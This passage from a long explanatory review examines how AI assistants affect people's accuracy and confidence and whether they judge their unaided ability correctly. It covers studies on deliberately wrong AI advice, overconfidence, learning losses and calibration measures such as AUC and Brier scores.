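Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. In the paid groups of study 2, confidence averaged 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. Most people with AI were therefore acting sensibly on what they believed, but their belief was wrong. On the average figures, they would have lost about 38 cents over six questions, compared with 7 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

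### How far the film questions generalise

Accuracy fell because the researchers intended the advice to be wrong, so the fall doesn't show how accurate people are with AI in general. Only two of the 18 recorded answers, a green turtle and a mostly white football kit, would be acceptable under their marking scheme. People who copied every answer would have scored 11% on average, and the unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

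The marking may also have slightly favoured people without AI. One question was about the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The full answer is a blue Toyota Aygo, but "a car" was acceptable. Someone with no idea could get credit for guessing "a car", while someone who copied the AI's more specific but wrong answer, "Fiat 500", presumably could not.

The fall in people's willingness to decline questions is more informative, but whether it is a problem depends on the assistant, since someone with a reliable source has little reason to decline. In July 2026, the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed the question about Monica's vehicle but answered most of the others correctly. A person using one of these assistants would have been right to answer most of the questions she had previously declined. Marcoccia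 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether willingness to decline falls as much when the advice is usually correct.

The exception was the question about the vehicle. One model's answer was a scooter, another's was that Monica has no car of her own, and the third's was a Toyota Auris. Each came with supporting detail, as did the correct answers to the other questions. Better models give people fewer wrong answers to catch, but the text may give no sign of which answers are wrong.

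### Following an assistant that is sometimes wrong

To test whether people can tell good advice from bad, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave them both in three experiments with 1,372 people. The experiments used puzzles modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

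In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles, some of them with an assistant based on GPT-4o that they could consult. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles.

People without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Those who consulted it followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny.

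The figure of 79.8% overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Without the assistant, participants got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many who "followed" a wrong answer had probably already thought of it themselves. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone failed to examine it, since a person can check a tempting answer and still find it convincing.

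Access to the assistant raised people's average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0, even though about half of its advice was wrong. People who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident. Overall, people with the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles. If we read the confidence ratings as the percentage of puzzles people expected to solve, those with the assistant overestimated their performance by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for people working alone.

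This seems to conflict with the results on the law-school problems, where people overestimated their scores by as much with GPT-4o as without it. The accuracy of the advice probably explains much of the difference. GPT-4o got 68% of the law-school problems right, and people's scores rose about as much as their estimates of them. Shaw and Nave's assistant was right half the time, and people's scores rose much less than their confidence. On the film questions, the advice was nearly always wrong, and people's confidence rose while their scores fell sharply. The tasks differ in many other ways, but in all three, people were more confident when they had an assistant, however accurate its advice was.

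Part of this confidence may come from how the answers are written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read language models' answers to test and trivia questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are all now old. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the mean AUC was .54 for long explanations, and .57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure").

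The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people who read the models' normal explanations did, with AUCs of about .75 to .78 compared with about .6. The probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations did not convey. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers than other readers.

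Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that expressed more or less certainty. People's confidence fell when the wording was doubtful. In a simulation that kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, their estimates became more accurate. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because people can know that a model is probably wrong without knowing the right answer. Participants had to choose an answer, but they might have used that knowledge if they had been able to say "I don't know".

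### Is it rational to rely on the assistant?

One objection is that people are right to follow an adviser that is usually right, even if it sometimes misleads them. Shaw and Nave's results support this objection surprisingly well. In their first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by about 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 14. On those figures, the assistant would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

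People can also lose accuracy by overriding an assistant. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions after seeing a model's answer, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Marcoccia and colleagues reply that the objection can't apply to their experiments, because the advice was nearly always wrong and so following it could not have been sensible delegation. But whether trust is reasonable depends on what a person knows at the time. A traveller who misses a train because of a misprinted timetable wasn't foolish to rely on it. The participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the model, and they got no feedback that would have revealed it. Many had probably used assistants that answered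 film questions well.

Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that people with AI got fewer questions right than people without it, so some must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. Losing those answers matters, but it doesn't show that they were irrational. Someone who is 60% sure of her own memory and thinks the assistant is 90% reliable should give up her answer for the assistant's, even though hers will sometimes be right.

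People's behaviour when accuracy mattered is stronger evidence against the objection. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, but payment alone also improved accuracy among people who could consult AI about the films.

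So at least some people had been accepting wrong answers they could have caught. That may be a reasonable way to save effort on a film quiz with nothing at stake, but it is harder to defend when mistakes have serious consequences. Even with payment and feedback, people in Shaw and Nave's experiment followed more than half of the wrong advice they saw.

Relying on an assistant is also different from being confident in it. A rational person who follows an assistant's answer would be only as confident in it as the assistant's record on that kind of question warrants. The researchers chose questions that the models often got wrong, and people who judge an assistant by its usual record will overrate it on such questions. Their overconfidence may well be smaller in ordinary use.

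Confidence was similar for right and wrong answers, and the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why. On the law-school problems in the first study, the gap was about five points. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about equally confident whether the assistant had been set to give correct or wrong advice. A user who can't spot a good assistant's mistakes can still do better on average by following it. But if she is about 80% sure of every answer, her confidence doesn't help her choose which ones to check.

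## Expecting to do as well without the assistant

Someone who trusts every answer an assistant gives her may still doubt that she could have found any of them herself. When the parent believes she could have written her page on vaccines without the assistant, she is predicting how well she would do alone. The page can't show whether she is right, because it combines her work with the assistant's.

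A test she took last month can't show it either, since she may have learned from the assistant or got out of practice while using it. To find out, she would have to write a similar page later without the assistant. Her own sense of being ready is a poor substitute. Chicago Booth's *Easier seen than done* describes research by Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien on watching others perform a skill, as in a how-to video. The more people watched, the better they thought they could do it themselves, but watching did not make them any better. A person who watches an assistant solve one problem after another may overestimate their own ability in a similar way.

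### An estimate that did not move

In their first study of law-school problems, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants before they started to estimate how many problems they would solve with the AI and how many without it. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions in the past tense.

| | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With GPT-4o | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
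| Without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 (a separate sample) |

After people worked through 20 problems with GPT-4o, their average estimate of how well they would do unaided barely changed. It went from 11.25 to 11.21 among the 110 people with the lowest scores, and from 12.91 to 12.18 among the 22 with the highest. Some may have repeated their first answer from memory. But on the same questionnaire, people raised the estimate of their assisted score by about half a problem, so they were not simply repeating their earlier answers.

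By the end, participants also credited the AI with adding 4.9 problems to their score, up from their estimate of 4.3 beforehand. Judging by the separate sample, the real gain was about 3.5.

The AI users still overestimated what they could do alone, probably by about two problems. But they already believed this before they solved anything with GPT-4o, and people who never use an assistant overestimate themselves too. The AI users' estimate of 11.6 lies between those of two unaided groups. The group in the second study guessed 13.6, and the figures that Fernandes and colleagues fitted to the earlier sample give a guess of about 10.7 for someone with that sample's average score.

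None of the AI users took a test without GPT-4o, so the study can't show whether an hour of pasting in questions made them better or worse at logic. If they got worse, an unchanged estimate would have become less accurate. The average could also have stayed steady because some people raised their estimates while others lowered theirs. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who use an assistant automatically come to see its skill as their own.

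People can even be slightly too pessimistic about working alone. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked some people to predict how long simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, would take with and without a chatbot, and had others do the tasks. The predictions for working alone were accurate, averaging 99 seconds against an actual 94, though people expected the work to take more mental effort than it did. This is another case in which people misjudged the assistant much more than themselves, as they expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds and it saved 7.5. People have little room to overrate themselves on tasks this easy, so the result may not carry over to harder ones.

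### Why search engines may be different

Search engines seem to make people more confident in their own knowledge, an effect GPT-4o did not have here. In Ward's experiments, people who had used Google predicted higher scores on a later quiz without it. In experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, people who had searched online gave higher ratings to their knowledge of subjects they had not looked up.

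One possible reason is that an assistant's contribution is easier to see than a search engine's. Participants pasted a problem into a chat window and got back several sentences they had plainly not written. People can more easily mistake a fact they found on Google for something they already knew. *Mind or Machine?* fits this explanation, since a conversational agent did not raise people's opinion of their own thinking and memory the way a search engine did.

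Fisher and Oppenheimer's *Harder Than You Think* (2021) suggests that people notice help more when it comes after a delay or when they have to choose to get it. Across eight experiments with 2,440 people, participants judged themselves more accurately under those conditions. People who use a chat window have to write a message and wait for the reply, which reminds them each time that they are using help. Software that finishes their sentences as they type doesn't remind them, so its users may be more likely to overrate themselves. The reminder may also fade, and a writer who has mixed an assistant's ideas with her own for an afternoon may not remember a week later which were hers.

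The kind of task may matter just as much. Unlike a trivia question, a logic problem gives people little to half-remember. Someone who couldn't see why an option was wrong until GPT-4o explained it also has recent evidence that she needed the help.

The researchers also asked for the prediction in different ways. Fernandes and colleagues asked for a score "using the AI" and a score "without AI use" on the same questionnaire, which almost invites people to work out what the AI adds. The words "without AI" can't be the whole explanation, because Ward's participants also knew they would not have Google. Another difference is that Ward compared people who had used Google with people who had struggled without it, while Fernandes and colleagues compared the same people before and after. Any part of Ward's gap that came from the group without Google losing confidence would not appear in a before-and-after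 comparison, though that loss is unlikely to explain the whole effect of searching.

These explanations lead to different predictions about ordinary use. If seeing what the assistant wrote helps keep people from overrating themselves, they will overrate themselves more as assistants blend into the software they already use. If overrating depends on the task instead, people who ask an assistant for facts may already overrate themselves, even in a chat window.

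### Practising with help, then working alone

In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had some high-school students practise mathematics alone, some with GPT Base, a standard chatbot built on GPT-4, and some with GPT Tutor, a version that gave hints and withheld the answer. Everyone then took a test without AI. The researchers also asked students how they thought they had done.

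According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the standard chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those who practised alone, but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who practised alone.

PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that students who had used the standard chatbot felt they had learned as much as their peers, although they had learned less. Those who had used the tutor thought they had done significantly better than the others, but they had done about the same.

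Both groups overrated themselves compared with the students who practised alone. Students who used the standard chatbot did worse than those who practised alone but didn't rate themselves lower, while students who used the tutor did about as well but rated themselves higher. A school that looked only at test scores would conclude that the tutor had solved the problem, and would miss that its users overrated how they had done.

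The practice sessions may explain the tutor group's mistake. Suppose students working alone solve 40 of 100 practice problems. Students with the tutor, solving 127% more, would solve about 91. A student who did that well, and did much of the work herself, has good reason to think she has mastered the topic. To judge her ability correctly, she would have to remember how many hints she needed. However, the students reported how much they had learned and how well they had done rather than predicting their scores, so we can't tell from these results how many marks anyone was off by.

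The evidence is more encouraging among professional programmers. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two Trio tasks, and half had a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the full, correct code. All of them then took a 27-point quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellows programme supported the study, says participants knew that a quiz would follow but that the researchers encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

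The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations, and were not significantly faster. They also reported having learned less than the others did, so they noticed, at least roughly, that using the assistant had reduced their learning. So did the people in Melumad and Yun's experiments who learned from AI summaries.

But participants answered that question after the quiz. A programmer who has just failed to find a bug in Trio code has learned something about her grasp of Trio, and might have rated herself higher ten minutes earlier. The comparison was also exploratory, meaning Shen and Tamkin had not committed to it in advance, and they did not ask anyone to predict a quiz score. It shows that people can recognise the gap once a test has exposed it, but not that they would have recognised it when the code ran, which is when they would normally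 move on to the next task.

Recordings of their screens suggest why that moment might mislead them. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and the largest difference in quiz scores was on finding bugs. Four of the 26 people working without AI failed to finish the second task in time, while everyone with AI finished it. People who used the assistant therefore got much less practice and much less evidence of their own weaknesses.

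Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, and another four who kept asking it to find and fix their mistakes averaged 24%. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two others let the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood, and also did well. Until those questions, their sessions looked almost the same as those of the people who delegated everything. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers or more curious about Trio.

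Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested the loss of unaided ability on a larger scale but did not measure self-assessment. They describe current assistants as "short-term collaborators" that supply instant answers, whereas a good mentor sometimes declines to help. Across three experiments, 1,222 people worked on fractions or reading comprehension, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. After about ten minutes, those with the assistant lost access to it, and everyone faced three more problems that they could answer or skip.

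| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could avoid exclusion by copying from GPT-5. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took without help before the practice began. The difference shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

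In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about as many as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well before practice, so the gap is less likely to be due to weaker students asking for more answers, though the groups could have differed in how much they cared.

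If skipping reflected how people rated their own ability, it would be evidence against inflation, because a person who believes she can do fractions as well without the assistant has no reason to skip one. But a wrong answer carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues read skipping as a loss of persistence, and someone can give up on a problem that she is sure she could solve. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone "never learn what they are capable of". This is plausible in the fraction experiments, because people saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer. Those who worked alone therefore regularly learned of their own mistakes, while those who copied correct answers did not. The researchers could have tested the idea simply by asking people, just before the last three problems, how many they expected to solve.

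### The "LLM fallacy"

In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) name the mistake that such a question would test for. They define the fallacy as taking work done with a large language model (LLM) as evidence of one's own independent competence. A man who has sent a dozen fluent emails in Spanish with an assistant's help, and now believes he can write Spanish, has committed it. The mistake is about who has the skill, so it doesn't matter whether the emails contain errors. It also differs from relying on the assistant too much, because he could check every line with a Spanish colleague and still overestimate his own Spanish.

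Kim and colleagues say the fallacy has three conditions. The model has to produce something that would otherwise take expertise. The exchange has to be smooth enough that people don't notice where their contribution ends and the model's begins. And the result has to be as fluent as a skilled person's work. Under these conditions, they argue, people can't easily tell who did what, so they judge their own competence by the finished product. Because the model works out of sight, they also miss the experience of working through the problem, which might have corrected that judgment.

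The paper reports no experiment. It describes patterns in programming, hiring and education, which it does not present as controlled validation. Other studies address parts of the proposal. Experiments with programmers and school students confirm that people can do good work with an assistant and still have poor ability without it, so anyone who did infer their unaided ability from their assisted work would often be wrong.

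It is much less certain whether people make that inference. GPT-4o users in the study by Fernandes and colleagues met the first and third conditions, since their help was expert and fluently written. Yet they raised their estimate of their assisted score without changing their estimate of their unaided score. Kim and colleagues could reply that the second condition was missing, because anyone who pastes a problem into a separate window can see where the answer came from. The students with GPT Tutor fit the proposal better, since they reached answers through a mixture of hints and their own work and overrated how well they had done.

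That reply is reasonable, but it could make the proposal impossible to disprove if researchers call an exchange "smooth" only when people turn out to overrate themselves. They would need to measure smoothness separately, for instance by asking people which parts of a text they wrote, and then see whether those who can't tell also expect more of themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar test in which researchers vary how visible the assistance is.

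Some of Kim and colleagues' examples may not involve a mistaken belief, such as the person whose CV lists skills that depend on an assistant. They themselves cite research in which people did not feel that they owned AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. Similarly, an applicant who claims to write Spanish may know that he can't do so without the assistant. His CV would mislead an employer whether or not he believed it, but he would be surprised to fail an unaided test only if he did.

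### If the assistant is always there

All of this assumes that unaided ability is worth judging correctly. Some philosophers hold that tools can form part of a person's mind, a view known as the extended mind, and it suggests an argument that people who count an assistant's knowledge as their own are making no mistake:

1. A person's ability is whatever she can reliably bring to bear on a problem.
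2. The assistant is reliably at hand.
3. So what she can do with the assistant is part of her ability.
4. So she makes no mistake when she counts its knowledge as her own.

Everyday practice supports the first premise. People don't judge an accountant by how well she adds up columns in her head, or a short-sighted driver by how he drives without glasses. The second premise is true most of the day for someone who carries a phone.

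The classic example comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes in it everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as another person believes it before she recalls it, because the notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for her.

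Like Otto's notebook, an assistant is easy to consult, and many people trust its answers about as readily as Otto trusts his notes. But the notebook contains only things Otto once accepted and wrote down. The parent has never considered most of what an assistant could tell her about vaccines, and she may get a different answer if she words the question differently. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past acceptance is essential. But without a limit like this, anyone with a phone would already believe most of what is on the internet. A folder of explanations the parent had read, checked and saved would be much more like Otto's notebook than the assistant is.

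Even if the assistant did qualify, the conclusion would not cover predictions about working without it. Suppose Otto believes, thanks to his notebook, that the museum is on 53rd Street. He would still be wrong to say that he could find it without the notebook. Likewise, the parent might be entitled to say "I know how vaccines work" but mistaken to say "I could have written this myself", because the second claim is about what she could do without the assistant.

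The second premise is false in an exam without devices. A student who has been counting the assistant's knowledge as her own will revise too little and do badly. She has to prepare for the exam she will actually sit, and her prediction about that exam is wrong. A defender of the argument could reply that schools should test people with their assistants, since they will have them for the rest of their lives. That may be right for some subjects, but she would still be unprepared for this exam. Liu and colleagues add that some skills matter because they help people learn others. A pupil who can't do fractions will have trouble learning algebra, even if she never again has to add two fractions by hand.

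The argument has a further problem when the assistant is available but wrong. The parent needs to notice that the booster date doesn't apply in her country, or that a sentence about antibodies contradicts the one before it. Having the assistant's answers doesn't enable her to catch its mistakes, and if she can't, the two of them together are no more reliable than the assistant alone. Something like this happened on the law-school problems, where people working with GPT-4o scored slightly below GPT-4o by itself.

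A user could ask a second assistant to check the first, which would catch some errors, and there will be fewer to catch as assistants improve. On a task where the assistant is almost never wrong, her own lack of skill usually matters little. But she has to know which tasks those are, and what to do when two assistants disagree. Shen and Tamkin's programmers lost most on finding bugs, the skill they would need to check an assistant's code. A programmer who counts the assistant's knowledge as her own may reasonably expect to finish tomorrow's task, but she shouldn't expect to notice if the code has a fault.

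## Measuring whether an assistant distorts users' self-assessment

To test whether a programmer who has used an assistant judges her own skill accurately, a researcher could ask how many faults she expects to find in ten new programs without the assistant, then have her look for them. Asking how sure she is of each answer would also show whether she can tell which answers are doubtful. To learn whether the assistant made her overconfident, the researcher needs the same measurements from people who did not use it.

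### Scoring one person's confidence

Suppose a user answers six questions about vaccines without help, and after each one gives the probability that her answer is right.

| Question | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 80% | Wrong | 0.64 |
| 3 | 80% | Right | 0.04 |
| 4 | 70% | Right | 0.09 |
| 5 | 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |
| 6 | 50% | Wrong | 0.25 |

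Let c be her confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, let o be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let n be the number of answers. Her overestimation is

(1/n) Σ c − (1/n) Σ o

A user whose average confidence is 71.7% but who gets 50% of the answers right has overestimated herself by 21.7 points. Opposite errors cancel in this measure, so someone who is 30 points too sure of half her answers and 30 points too doubtful about the other half gets a perfect score of zero.

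Sensitivity is about whether she was more confident when she was right. To calculate the AUC, pair every right answer with every wrong one:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got the higher confidence + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Pairing each of her three right answers with each of her three wrong ones gives nine pairs. She was more confident in the right answer in seven of them and equally confident in one, so her AUC is 7.5/9, or 0.83. That is well above the average of 0.62 among GPT-4o users on the law-school problems. She ranks her answers well but still overestimates how well she did. If she had time to check only the three answers she was least sure of, she would find two of her three mistakes.

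The AUC would be the same if she lowered every rating by 20 points, so it can't reveal overestimation. It is undefined for someone who gets everything right or everything wrong, which happens often on a short test. It is also unstable with so few pairs. If she had rated her wrong answer to question 2 at 75% instead of 80%, her AUC would have been 0.89, and at 85% it would have been 0.78.

The Brier score, which forecasters use to grade weather predictions, is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

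(1/n) Σ (c − o)²

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who answers "50%" every time always gets 0.25. This user's squared errors add up to 1.39, which gives her a score of 0.23, only slightly better. Nearly half of that sum comes from the one wrong answer she was 80% sure of. If she lowered every rating by 21.7 points, her overestimation would disappear and her score would improve to 0.18.

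If an answer has a probability p of being right and she reports c, her expected score on it is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is smallest when she reports p, so she can't improve her expected score by overstating or understating her confidence. This makes the Brier score a good basis for paying participants or for training rewards. The second term depends on the questions, and it shrinks as right answers become more certain. Someone who is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time gets 0.24. Someone who is 95% sure and right 85% of the time gets a better score, 0.14, although she overestimates by 10 points. An assistant that taught people a lot could therefore improve their Brier scores while making them overconfident.

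A calibration curve shows where on the scale the errors lie. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and, for each group, plot

share right = (1/nₖ) Σ o, against average confidence = (1/nₖ) Σ c

where nₖ is the number of answers in the group and the sums cover only those answers. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. This user's three most confident answers average 83%, and two of them (67%) were right. The other three average 60%, and one (33%) was right. Both points lie below the diagonal, but three answers are far too few to fix a point. Pooling answers from many people solves that and creates another problem, because an overconfident person and an underconfident one can together land on the diagonal. So can someone who says "50%" every time, gets half right, and has no idea which half.

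### Why short tests can't use the most refined measure

AUC depends on how well someone does the task, though not on whether their ratings are high or low overall, as *The future of metacognition research* explains. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on large existing datasets and found that AUC was more than two standard deviations higher on easy versions of a task than on hard ones. If an assistant teaches one group more than another, that group may find the test easier and get a higher AUC without judging their own knowledge any better.

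Psychologists use meta-d′ to try to correct for the effect of task difficulty on measures of how well confidence tracks accuracy. In a task with two options, d′ measures how well a person tells the options apart, and meta-d′ is the value of d′ that her confidence ratings alone would imply. The M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, is 1 when her confidence reflects all the information behind her answers, and lower when some of it is lost. In Rahnev's comparison, the M-ratio changed only slightly with difficulty.

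An estimate of how well someone's confidence tracks their accuracy depends on how often they are right and wrong at each confidence level, and a short test supplies only a few answers at each level. When Rahnev used samples of 50 answers, people's results on odd-numbered and even-numbered questions correlated at only .42 on average across all the measures. With 100 answers the correlation was .86, and Rahnev recommends at least that many for studying differences between individuals. Even with 400 answers, M-ratios, one such estimate, varied considerably from day to day, and *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found poor reliability over time.

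A study that only compares group averages can partly compensate by recruiting more people. But the law-school test had 20 questions with five options each, and few participants would answer 100 questions about vaccines. For most studies of assistants, measuring overestimation and AUC is the practical choice, as long as the researchers also report how well each group scored.

### The model's confidence and the user's

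Computer scientists apply the same formulas to language models, so a model's calibration (how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy) is easy to confuse with its users' calibration. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and describes work that adapts meta-d′ to models. It also distinguishes calibration from what some researchers call faithful calibration, in which the certainty a model expresses matches its internal uncertainty. A faithfully calibrated model can still be wrong more often than its wording suggests if its internal uncertainty is inaccurate.

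Measuring an assistant's calibration doesn't show whether users judge their own understanding accurately. Suppose an assistant reports 95% confidence in its answers about vaccines and is right 95% of the time. A parent reads ten of its answers, expects to score eight out of ten on a test without the assistant's help, and scores five. She has overestimated her own knowledge even though the assistant is perfectly calibrated. Another parent might use a badly overconfident assistant, learn little, and know that she has learned little.

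A model's calibration affects a user's judgement of how likely the assistant is to be right, if the assistant tells her its confidence and she takes notice. A developer who publishes only the model's calibration has not shown that users know what they themselves can do.

### An invented comparison

Suppose researchers assign people at random to three groups. One consults no source, another reads an explanation of vaccines on a page, and the third gets the same explanation from an assistant. Everyone then predicts their own score on a test and takes it unaided.

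| Group | Predicted score | Actual score | Overestimation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No source | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Same text, no chatbot | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Assistant | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

The assistant teaches people something, since its users score 20 points higher than people with no source. But they predict scores 30 points higher. The inflation due to the assistant is

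(predicted − actual, with the assistant) − (predicted − actual, in the comparison group)

The assistant accounts for 10 points of the 20-point gap when compared with no source, and 15 when compared with the text. Someone who saw only the test scores of the first and last groups would recommend the assistant. Estimating how much of the gap it caused also requires the gaps in the other groups.

Of the 15 points, 10 come from assistant users predicting higher scores than the text readers do, and 5 come from their scoring lower. A warning against overconfidence might lower their predictions, but only better learning would raise their scores.

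Differences in score can themselves affect overestimation, because guesses tend to bunch towards half marks. Here that would widen the gap in the group with no source, so the 10-point figure may be too low.

Averages from a real study have a margin of error. If individual gaps typically lie about 25 points from their group's average, a study with 34 people per group would have a margin of about 12 points on each comparison, so the 10-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 200 people per group, the margin would be about 5 points.

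### The steps of a sound evaluation

A real study would need a few more steps:

1. Everyone rates their knowledge and takes a short test.
2. The researchers assign people to groups at random.
3. People use the assistant, or whatever their group gets instead, for the same length of time.
4. They read a description of the coming test and predict their score.
5. They take that test without help, on questions they have not seen.
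6. Days or weeks later, they predict their score on another such test and take it.

The baseline reveals any overestimation that people already had and any chance differences between groups. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an experiment with most of these steps. At the start, 211 American undergraduates rated their knowledge of blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing at 1.5 out of 10 on average and answered 30% of the questions correctly. A baseline can also influence later ratings, because people may stick to their first number. Researchers could check for this by leaving out the baseline for a random part of each group.

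Random assignment rules out the explanation that overconfident people are more drawn to assistants, but only if researchers compare the groups as assigned. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, about a third of the students allowed to use AI never used the ChatGPT account they were given. Excluding them would have meant comparing self-selected users with the whole control group.

All the students had up to 35 minutes to learn about their topic and write an essay, so that the effect of less study time would not be mistaken for worse teaching. As a result, the experiment doesn't capture how many people ordinarily use an assistant to finish sooner.

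Participants have to make their predictions before the test, because taking it shows them what they don't know. The description of the test should give the number and type of questions, with an example, and state that no phone or assistant will be available. Otherwise one person may imagine a recall quiz and another an essay written with Google open. Asking for a prediction might change how hard people try. Yu and colleagues avoided that risk by having some people predict how often they would use AI on simple tasks and having others do the tasks. The average prediction was 33%, and the actual rate was 47%. That design can measure a group's error but not an individual's, so a better option here is to have a few participants take the test without making a prediction.

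New questions prevent people from scoring well by repeating the assistant's sentences. Maier and colleagues, for instance, tested people on the same fraction operations they had practised, but with different numbers. Researchers also have to make sure that people take the test without help. Contractor and Reyes had proctors in the room, and students who had been using AI still broke the rules on the first test more often than the others. When the researchers excluded everyone who admitted to breaking the rules, the benefit of AI fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Such cheating hides overestimation because it raises the scores with which people's self-assessments are compared.

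The delayed test shows whether people retain what they learned and whether their confidence fades with their knowledge. Contractor and Reyes brought students back after about a week without having told them there would be more tests, and none reported having studied. The group without AI fell from 57% to 50% correct, and its average self-rating fell from 4.8 to 3.8. These students evidently noticed that they were forgetting, but a rating out of ten can't show whether their confidence fell as much as it should have.

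### Common faults

Many studies calculate the difference between people's self-ratings and their test scores, even though the two aren't measured in the same units. A person who rates her understanding 4 out of 5 has not predicted a score of 80%. On the scale that Contractor and Reyes used, 10 meant "I am an expert", so a student could reasonably give herself a 5 and expect to answer nearly all the questions on an introductory test. Ratings like these can still show whether one randomly assigned group feels more knowledgeable than another. To find out whether either group overestimates itself, researchers have to ask participants to predict their scores in the same units as the test.

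Another fault is to ask users only about work they did with the assistant. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics students who had no AI, unrestricted AI or a guided version. The unrestricted group had the highest average on the fourth practice exercise. On the accompanying quiz, which students took without help, the guided group averaged 16 points more than the unrestricted group, although the difference could have been chance. A student could have accurately judged how the practice went and still have been badly wrong about the quiz.

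Without a comparison group, people's ordinary overconfidence looks like an effect of the assistant. In the research by Fernandes and colleagues, GPT-4o would have seemed clearly responsible for its users' overconfidence if the second study had not included people working alone.

When researchers sort people by the same test they use to judge them, regression to the mean makes bad luck on that test look like overconfidence, as in the Dunning-Kruger dispute. To find out whether assistants mislead weak students most, researchers should use the baseline test to identify the weak students in every group.

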